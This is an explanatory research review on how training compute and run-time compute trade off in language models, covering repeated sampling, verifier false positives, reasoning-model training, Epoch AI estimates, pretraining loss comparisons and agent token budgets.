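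A forecaster can therefore measure success rates over a modest number of tries and estimate coverage at much larger numbers. But no finite sample can distinguish a problem the model solves once in a million tries from one it never solves. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that coverage levels off at one minus the share of problems the model can never solve, and the power law does not indicate how large that share is.

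### Ten thousand tries per problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made repeated sampling a serious subject. It drew 10,000 answers per problem from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on two sets of maths word problems, a set of formal proofs and a set of programming-contest problems. On all four, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) rose smoothly with the number of tries. With enough tries, the 8-billion-parameter model solved more problems than GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, solved in one try.

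The gains were largest for models that rarely succeeded in a single try. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on competition maths. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming contests. The maths problems are graded only on the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as correct. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to the easier, grade-school set and found 96 sound, including most of those on problems the model rarely solved. They didn't check Pythia's reasoning or any reasoning on the competition problems, so the 57% may include some guesses.

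Their best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports and requests from public software projects, where the model has to edit the code until the project's tests pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resolved 43%. Even five attempts were good value:

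| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues resolved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The 56% figure is coverage, the share of issues for which at least one of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's own tests. A user would need those tests to get the same result. For 11.3% of the issues, the tests sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same code, but excluding those issues gave similar figures.

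More tries from a small model were not always the best use of run-time compute. At equal run-time FLOP, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on the two sets of word problems and the formal proofs, but the larger model was almost always better on the programming contests. None of the eight Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, solved any contest problems in 10,000 tries, perhaps because their training data contained little code. On a chart of training against run-time compute, the Pythia models are to the left of the vertical arm, at least for any budget that someone might pay for.

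### A small model against one 14 times larger

Brown and colleagues compared only run-time compute. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues also counted training compute and asked whether a developer with a fixed total amount of compute should train a larger model or run a small one for longer.

The small model was a version of Google's PaLM 2, tested on 500 competition maths questions. Besides plain sampling, Snell and colleagues used two methods that needed extra training. In one, the model revised its own earlier answers. In the other, a trained scorer rated each step of a solution, and a search continued from the most promising partial solutions. They sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the small model got them right in 2,048 tries, and used whichever settings worked best at each level. Choosing settings this way took as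 little as a quarter of the compute needed to reach the same accuracy by scoring many independent answers.

The larger model had about 14 times as many parameters, trained on the same amount of data, and gave one answer per question. Lifetime compute, as before, is 6ND + 2NQ for the small model if it answers each question once, and 14 times that for the large one. If the small model may use m times as much run-time compute as a single answer takes, its total is 6ND + m × 2NQ. Setting the totals equal gives

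m = 14 + 39 × D/Q

The small model's allowance therefore depends on how much people will use it. Snell and colleagues tested three volumes of use.

| Tokens generated per training token (Q/D) | Run-time compute allowed per question, as a multiple of one answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

At low volume, the small model did better on easy and medium questions and sometimes on harder ones. At the highest volume, training the larger model was usually better, though extra run-time compute could still be preferable on the easiest questions. None of the methods made much progress on the hardest questions at any budget, so training the larger model was the better choice there. Snell and colleagues concluded that training compute and run-time compute are not interchangeable one for one.

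The comparison somewhat favored the small model, so its losses on hard questions are better established than its wins on easy ones. The large model answered each question only once, though voting over a few samples would probably have improved its results too. Snell and colleagues enlarged the model without giving it more data, which is probably not the best way to use 14 times as much training compute. They also left out the compute needed to estimate difficulty, and for the comparison with the larger model they sorted the questions by true success rates, which a user wouldn't know.

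### Results since 2024

Later work has mostly strengthened the case for small models on tasks of moderate difficulty. *Large Language Monkeys* and Snell and colleagues used models that are now very old, but newer models show the same pattern. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model with a well-chosen search method and a trained scorer beat a 405-billion-parameter model on a standard set of 500 maths problems. A 7-billion-parameter model beat the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The best method varied with the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. The scorer is also a trained model, so its training compute counts towards the small system's total.

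*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) makes a comparison closer to ordinary use, between two programming models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family. The 7-billion-parameter model had eight tries, with visible tests used to choose among them, and the 32-billion-parameter model had one. Separate hidden tests were used to check whether the chosen program was correct.

| Benchmark | 7 billion parameters, eight tries | 32 billion parameters, one try |
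|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

If all answers are equally long, eight from the small model take about 1.75 times as many FLOP as one from the large model. Yet the small model finished 1.3 to 5.9 times faster on the same hardware. With a single user, a chip spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, and eight answers generated in parallel can share each fetch. A FLOP count can therefore overstate the time and electricity that extra attempts use.

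On BigCodeBench, the larger model was 8.7 points ahead with one try, but only 1.4 points ahead in coverage after 50 tries. So its lead came mostly from solving problems more reliably that both models could solve. On LiveCodeBench, the gap in coverage after 50 tries was still 5.7 points, and 57% of the tasks had no correct program after 500 tries.

Multi-step tasks show a similar pattern. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared GLM-5.2, a leading open model, with Tmax-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, on jobs that require many typed commands, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 completed 72.8% of the jobs in one attempt. Tmax-9B completed 55.1% in one attempt and 84.0% in at least one of 32. On the harder benchmark, Tmax-9B completed 61.8% in at least one of 32 attempts, about the same as the 62.3% that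 GLM-5.2 completed in one.

All of these studies used models that had already been trained. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* calculates that developers who plan for repeated sampling from the start should choose smaller models and train them on more data.

### Votes and scorers

A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so a model that makes 10,000 attempts needs only one to be correct. Most tasks have no such checker. The usual substitutes are to submit the most common answer or the one that a trained model scores highest.

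Both substitutes stop improving long before coverage does. Brown and colleagues applied them to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to competition maths problems. A hundredfold increase in run-time compute, from 100 to 10,000 tries, raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4% but raised accuracy with the best selection method only from 40.5% to 41.4%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage on hard geometry problems from 60.3% to 68.9%, but accuracy with a trained verifier stayed at about 38%.

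Bay and Yearick show that as the number of tries grows, voting accuracy must settle at the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is right. In practice, accuracy reaches that level within a few dozen tries. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. At least one of ten tries will be right 97% of the time, but a vote among a thousand tries will almost certainly be wrong because the most common answer is wrong. On problems like this one, extra votes reduce accuracy.

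A trained scorer can in principle find a rare right answer, but its scores are unreliable, and a search can exploit their errors. In experiments by Snell and colleagues, heavy search on easy questions made results worse. Some of the solutions it selected ended with needless repetitive steps that the scorer rated highly, and others were only one or two steps long.

Asking several models to judge doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. In one set of maths answers that Iyengar examined, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. On a set of hard science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the same change raised accuracy by as much as 4.8 points.

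Small models are also worse at picking out successful attempts. Suvarna and colleagues took 32 attempts per job from another 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, and asked different models to choose the most promising. A random choice would have succeeded 42.0% of the time and a perfect one 85.0%. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54.2% when choosing among its own attempts, and GLM-5.2 reached 64.6% with the same attempts. On one job, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of the 32 attempts as successes, though only one had worked. A developer who replaces a large model with many attempts from a small one may still need the large model to choose among them, in which case the system still requires the large model's training compute.

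### Why a few false positives set a ceiling

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Suppose again that a model is right 1% of the time. The verifier accepts every right answer but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. Out of 1,000 tries, about 10 are right, and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones pass. The submitted answer therefore has about a one in six chance of being right, however many tries the model makes.

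Iyengar gives the exact formula. Let a be the chance that a try is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. Then

accuracy after k tries = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

In the example, a is 0.01 and s is 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0595. The bracketed term approaches 1 as k grows, so accuracy cannot exceed a/s, which is 16.8%.

| Tries | Coverage | Accuracy with the imperfect verifier |
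|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 16.8% |

Raising the ceiling to 90% would require a verifier that accepts at most about one in 900 wrong answers. Weak models need stricter verifiers than strong ones because fewer of their answers are right. With the original 5% error rate, a model that is right half the time would have a ceiling of 95%.

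In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) looked for this ceiling in real programs. As the verifier, they used the short lists of tests that come with two popular benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They then judged whether programs were correct using much longer lists that other researchers had written for the same tasks. Among programs that passed the short lists, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the long ones. For several weaker models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked try by GPT-4o, so no number of tries could bring those models level with it.

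In a further analysis, a correct program earned one point, a false positive lost some number of points, and finding no passing program scored zero. When a false positive lost four points, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in the main test, even with free compute. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero. A model solves the easy tasks in the first few tries, so later tries go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

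Iyengar repeated part of this work and found that false positives become more common as models improve, which seems to contradict the earlier result. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed the short tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The two results are consistent because they measure different things. A strong model's mistakes tend to be near misses, which are harder to catch, but it makes so few that most of its passing programs are still correct.

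The ceiling matters less when the models are closer in ability. Galanti and colleagues also used the short HumanEval tests to choose among attempts and the long ones to grade the chosen ones, and their 7-billion-parameter model still beat the 32-billion-parameter one. Stroebl and colleagues also found that a subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect, and those tests can be improved.

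### Sampling with a biased judge

Many verifiers score answers instead of accepting or rejecting them. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) presents a model of this case that is simple enough to solve analytically. A regression stands in for the language model and produces numerical guesses scattered around its own estimate of the right answer. The judge has a separate estimate and gives higher scores to guesses with a smaller squared distance from it. The system draws k guesses and favours those with the highest scores.

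In an invented example, the correct answer is 11, the model's guesses centre on 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's estimate is 12. A single guess has an average squared error of 2. If the system draws four guesses and keeps the one closest to 12, the choice tends to land near 11, and the error falls to about 0.5 because the judge's upward bias offsets the model's downward bias. With a very large number of guesses, the judge will choose one that is almost exactly 12, so the result has the judge's bias instead of the model's, and the error rises to 1.

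Halder and Pehlevan show that this is general. When the judge's estimate is close enough to the truth, error falls steadily as the number of samples, k, grows. If the judge is perfect and the top-scoring answer is always chosen, error falls as 1/k². When the judge is far enough off, error falls only up to some best k and then rises. They also found a best k when they sampled from two small language models on grade-school maths and used other models as judges. Their formulas are for linear regression, so they won't predict the best k for a real language model. But extra samples can do harm wherever a judge consistently overrates certain wrong answers and there are enough samples to include them.

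### When coverage amounts to capability

The point where the iso-capability curve becomes vertical depends on the verifier. Suppose the threshold is 70% accuracy on a set of equally hard problems. With a perfect verifier, any model that is sometimes right can reach it, limited only by how many tries someone will pay for. With a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers, the ceiling reaches 70% only if the model is right at least 10.4% of the time on a single try. A weaker model needs more training or a better verifier, whatever its run-time budget. A better verifier can therefore lower the training compute required, even if the model that produces the answers hasn't improved.

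Coverage is a fair measure of capability for formal proofs, provided the theorem is stated correctly. It is also a fair measure for puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, and for attacks in which one success is enough and failures have little consequence. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed an example of such an attack, in which someone tries repeatedly to obtain harmful answers.

In software, how much a smaller model gains from many attempts depends on who writes the tests. Galanti and colleagues had a compressed version of their 7-billion-parameter model write its own tests, and with 50 tries on BigCodeBench it reached 53.5%, compared with 67.9% using the benchmark's tests. Many correct and incorrect programs gave identical results on the model's own tests, so no selection rule based on those results could tell them apart. Similarly, the 56% on SWE-bench Lite is a forecast of what the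 model could do for a team with excellent tests, and an overestimate for most other teams.

Checking a legal opinion, a diagnosis or a research plan can take nearly as much skill as producing it. Coverage is then only an upper bound on the accuracy a user would get, and accuracy after voting or scoring is a closer estimate. Some tasks also allow only one attempt. Suvarna and colleagues gave every attempt a fresh copy of the computer, but an agent can't start over after it deletes the wrong files on a live server or sends a bad offer in a negotiation.

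## What changed when models were trained to reason at length?

In repeated sampling, every attempt starts from scratch. If one attempt makes a mistake late in a proof, the next can't reuse the correct steps that came before it. A reasoning model instead uses its run-time compute sequentially, writing one long chain of thought in which it can try an approach, check the result, go back if something is wrong and build on the steps that worked.

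### Why working in sequence helps

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The model would need 194 attempts on average, or about 9,700 steps, to complete the task correctly once, and finding the correct attempt would still require a verifier.

Suppose the model checks each step before moving on, which takes as much compute as the step itself, and redoes any step that fails. If the checks are perfect, it finishes the task using about as much compute as 111 unchecked steps. If the checks miss one error in five, it uses about the same compute, but each finished step is right 97.8% of the time. The whole task then succeeds 33% of the time, which is 65 times the success rate of a single unchecked attempt.

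The example assumes that errors show up immediately and that the model never rejects a correct step. In real work, a bad assumption on the first page may cause no visible trouble until the last. The model also has to recognise its own mistakes, and if its checks caught none, the success rate would fall back to 0.5%. Long reasoning therefore still needs a verifier, as repeated sampling does, but the model now does part of the checking itself.

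Reasoning in sequence also allows longer calculations. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much step-by-step work a model can do before it produces a token. The model can go further by writing down an intermediate result, reading it back and continuing from there. Under the 2N rule, a thousand separate answers of 1,000 tokens each take about the same FLOP as one chain of a million tokens, although attention adds a good deal to the long chain. Only the chain lets a late step depend on everything before it. But the chain takes longer, because a computer has to generate its tokens one after another, whereas it can generate the thousand answers in parallel.

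### How a model learns to do this

OpenAI trains its o-series reasoning models, including o1 and o3, with "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought", but it has published little about the method. The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

DeepSeek started with a pretrained model, one that had already learned to predict the next token across a huge body of text. It then repeated three steps, using maths and programming problems whose answers a program can check.

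1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, mainly for whether the final result is right.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. It makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on a quantity called the advantage:

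advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Chains of reasoning that include a useful check end in the right answer more often, so training makes such checks more common even though it does not directly reward checking or backtracking. DeepSeek reported that in R1-Zero, the version it trained by reinforcement learning alone, answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American school maths contest, rose from about 16% to over 70%. Training compute and run-time compute increased together, which makes their effects hard to separate in what follows.

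If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of producing at least one right answer in a group of eight. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a base model that already solves the problems some of the time.

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 to reason used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 20% of what pretraining its base model took, and that it generated some 2 trillion tokens and cost about $1 million. All of this compute, including what was used to generate the tokens, counts as training compute. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 10^20 FLOP for reinforcement learning, but it had first learned to imitate reasoning chains from one of OpenAI's models, so that figure leaves out most of what produced its ability.

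### How much depends on the base model

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess as a controlled test of how pretraining and reasoning training interact. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them on examples of reasoning, and finally used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Each example was a small search tree written as text, listing possible continuations of the game and then the chosen line. This is roughly equivalent to the tree search in AlphaZero, except that the model has to produce the tree itself.

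Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, models that predicted human games better after pretraining solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best results came from prioritising pretraining, with reinforcement learning taking 5% of the compute at small budgets and 32% at large ones. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths text showed the same dependence on pretraining.

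Reinforcement learning raised the share of puzzles that a model solved in one try. For the larger models, though, the share solved in at least one of 16 tries hardly changed, and in some cases fell slightly. Much of the benefit was therefore greater reliability, with models solving in one try puzzles that had previously taken them up to 16. A developer with a perfect verifier could have achieved the same by sampling repeatedly from the original model. On hard puzzles, the training also brought out correct moves that the models had almost never played before, though it reinforced some wrong moves too.

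Researchers disagree about how far this applies to large language models. Shen and colleagues cite one group that found that base models caught up with their reasoning versions when both made many attempts, and another that found that reinforcement learning combined old skills into new ones. Both effects appear in the chess results. The distinction matters for the trade-off between training and run-time compute because a model that has only become more reliable has the same hard limits as its base model.

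### The o1 curves and the o3 result

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 with two charts that made run-time compute a central topic in AI. One plotted accuracy on the AIME against training compute, and the other plotted it against run-time compute. With compute on a logarithmic scale, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line in both charts. OpenAI gave no amounts of compute, so the charts showed that both kinds helped but not how much of one could replace the other.

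A later OpenAI chart extended the training curve to o3, which used ten times as much compute as o1. Epoch AI argues that the chart's compute axis almost certainly covers only reasoning training. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. That score would be implausible if the axis covered all of the model's training.

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% within the competition's $10,000 compute limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. These scores come from the announcement by François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark (reproduced in Willison, 2024).

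Only the difference between the two o3 scores isolates the effect of run-time compute. An extra 2.2 OOMs added 11.8 points and halved the share of puzzles that o3 failed. The jump from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7% was much larger, but it also reflects reasoning training, and OpenAI had included the benchmark's public training puzzles in o3's training. The 11.8-point gain came from sampling the reasoning model more times per puzzle, not from longer chains of reasoning. The ARC Prize listed six samples per puzzle for the lower-compute setting and 1,024 for the higher one.

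The result is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models passed 87.5% within a year at a small fraction of the cost, and the ARC Prize has moved to harder versions of the test.

### The tenfold estimate

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the benefit of reasoning as an amount of training compute. Epoch AI first fits an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of a family of ordinary models, such as the GPT series, as a function of pretraining compute. It then uses the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score. Dividing this by the compute of the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart gives the "compute-equivalent gain".

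The gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and of the same order of magnitude on two sets of maths problems. Epoch AI also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about ten.

The tenfold gain combines the effects of extra training and longer thinking, so it doesn't show that longer thinking alone can replace 90% of a model's training compute. Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "extended thinking" switched on and off roughly separates the two effects, because the model itself stays the same. Epoch AI found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally.

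If two factors contribute equally to a tenfold gain, each accounts for a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten). Extended thinking multiplied the number of output tokens by 10 to 20. So 1 to 1.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of run-time compute had the same effect as half an OOM of training compute, or roughly 2 to 2.6 OOMs of run-time compute for each OOM of training compute. This is a crude estimate from one pair of models, but it is a fairer measure of substitution than the tenfold gain.

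Even this split is imprecise, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. The half that Epoch AI assigns to training therefore includes some run-time compute. The two halves also depend on each other, since longer thinking probably helped as much as it did only because the model had learned to use it in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have gained little from the same number of tokens.

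Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models it studied used less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. If that increase had the same effect as 3.2 times as much pretraining, most of the training half of the gain came from a better method rather than more compute. A better method shifts the whole iso-capability curve instead of moving a developer along it, as longer thinking does.

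Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, for several reasons:

- The fitted curve includes newer models with better pretraining methods as well as more compute. This makes compute look more effective than it is, and may lead to an underestimate of the gain from reasoning.
- Some of the benchmark questions may have been in the training data.
- The model pairs are partly guesses. For instance, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, not GPT-4o.

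The gain also varies by task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the gain was four times as large on a maths contest as on the science questions. On about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, reasoning models did essentially no better than ordinary ones. Tasks with little improvement included guessing where a photo was taken and writing fiction. A forecaster who applied the factor of ten to a threshold such as "does a given job as well as a professional" would be assuming that the job benefits from reasoning as much as a maths contest does.

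### The same pretraining, a much better model

Late in 2026, OpenAI released data that allow a more direct comparison of base models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss is the average of −log p over text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other techniques harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

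As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Nor, in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of Pachocki's article, does writing a chain of thought reduce it. The loss therefore describes the base model with reasoning left out. Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, responded to OpenAI's data by comparing losses with scores on a general capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists these figures from the response:

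| Model | Approximate pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that rate, the difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a month of pretraining progress. GPT-4.5, which had more pretraining but was not trained to reason at length, was 15 months ahead of GPT-4o by the same measure but scored only ten points higher.

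*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. The figures are consistent with this, but we can't use them to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the longer answers it produces, or of other training after pretraining. Anthropic's models show that such training can matter without extended thinking. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, and only the last could use extended thinking.

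OpenAI measured loss on only a small set of held-out data from its own codebase, so the results show how well the models predict code rather than text in general. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons between models from before and after the change. This is less of a problem when comparing GPT-4o with o3, because both came after the change.

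According to OpenAI's figures, loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. thezvi concludes that almost all of the company's progress in that period came from what it did after pretraining. A forecast based only on pretraining compute would have missed most of that progress. But pretraining still matters. Cotra and Denain report that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did before.

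The results are less extreme for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared reasoning models whose base models had equal loss. Their capability scores rose over time about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So about half of the progress came from something other than lower loss, though that half includes both better training and more thinking per task.

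### Agents with larger token budgets

An agent is a model that does a task by taking actions, such as running commands, and reading the results. Its chain of thought can continue through hundreds of actions. Without retraining the model, evaluators can change how many tokens it may use, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect of this more thoroughly than most.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents attempted hacking problems with up to 50 million tokens each. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved around 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10, which means many earlier tests saved very little money per run by stopping agents early.

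*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to other fields. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with much larger budgets than usual. Agents could submit many answers, and a program condensed the earlier part of a run when it became too long for the model to read. The table shows the average gain from the usual budget (or the top of the usual range, where there is one) to the largest budget. The last two columns compare one long attempt with ten shorter ones that share the same total budget.

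| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain, points | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
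| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains on the two software benchmarks look small mainly because the usual budgets were already large. When AISI compared 1 million tokens with 10 million, performance on software tasks rose by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the test had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is equivalent to solving between one and two more.

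These scores partly measure coverage, because an agent succeeded if any of its submissions was right. In half the runs, the evaluators also told the agent whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with this feedback and by 8.3 without it. Nearly half the gain with feedback therefore depended on a perfect verifier, which people with a real question wouldn't have.

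The figures for ten attempts count a success if any attempt is right, which should give them an advantage. On the expert questions, ten short attempts overtook one long attempt at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens. The crossover took 9 to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, because a short attempt at such tasks runs out of tokens before making much progress. For three of the newest models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, one long attempt at the FrontierMath problems still did better than ten short ones at the largest budget. Repeated sampling greatly helped the weaker models of 2024, but newer models often gain more from continuing a single attempt.

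### Can older models catch up by using more tokens?

On hard tasks, extra tokens have not been enough for older models to match newer ones. AISI tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. If GPT-4o improved by that much, it would gain one step. Since progress rose with the logarithm of the budget, GPT-4o would need about eight tenfold increases, or 100 million times as many tokens, to reach 9.8 steps. That is too many tokens to test, and its progress would almost certainly level off long before then.

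McFadyen and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off at smaller budgets than most later models. On the network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score within the tested range. In every field, newer models could solve tasks that older ones could not, and in most fields they were also more reliable on the tasks they could solve.

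A newer model may have been trained with better methods rather than more compute, so sorting models by training compute is a more direct comparison than sorting them by age. Companies rarely publish the figures, so they have to be estimated. MIRI did this for several benchmarks and found that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, but that those with less could often reach the same score by using more tokens. Each token takes less compute if the model is smaller.

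An older or smaller model has much better prospects when the threshold is within its reach, as Tmax-9B's repeated attempts at command-line jobs showed. Newer models do not always solve such tasks with fewer tokens, either. McFadyen and colleagues found no significant fall in output tokens from one generation to the next on the FrontierMath problems and expert questions that a model could solve.

Longer tasks need larger token budgets whichever model does them. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that, across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs grows as a power of the time a human expert would take. If an evaluator keeps the budget fixed while moving to longer tasks, the results will therefore increasingly reflect the budget rather than the model's ability.

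## At what rate do the two kinds of compute exchange, and over what range?

Researchers have measured the exchange in board games, programming, maths and science questions, and several have tried to express it as one number. Most of the commonly cited numbers come from Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), a survey for Epoch AI. It appeared more than a year before the first reasoning models, so it covers the older techniques of overtraining, tree search, pruning, resampling (repeated sampling) and chain of thought.

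### Five techniques and a cut-off

An iso-capability curve bends, so each further reduction in one kind of compute requires a larger increase in the other. Villalobos and Atkinson treated an exchange as efficient while each small reduction in one kind required less than six times as many OOMs of the other. At the cut-off, saving another 0.1 OOM (about 20%) of one kind requires another 0.6 OOM (a factor of four) of the other. A technique's span is the part of the curve before this cut-off.

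Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces the survey's figures for the maximum span of each technique. The last column below shows the average exchange rate across the span, calculated as run-time OOMs divided by training OOMs.

| Technique | What the developer saves | Training OOMs | Run-time OOMs | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Run-time compute | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
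| Pruning | Run-time compute | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Tree search | Either | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Resampling, answers costly to check | Training compute | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Resampling, answers cheap to check | Training compute | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Chain of thought | Training compute | No estimate | No estimate | – |

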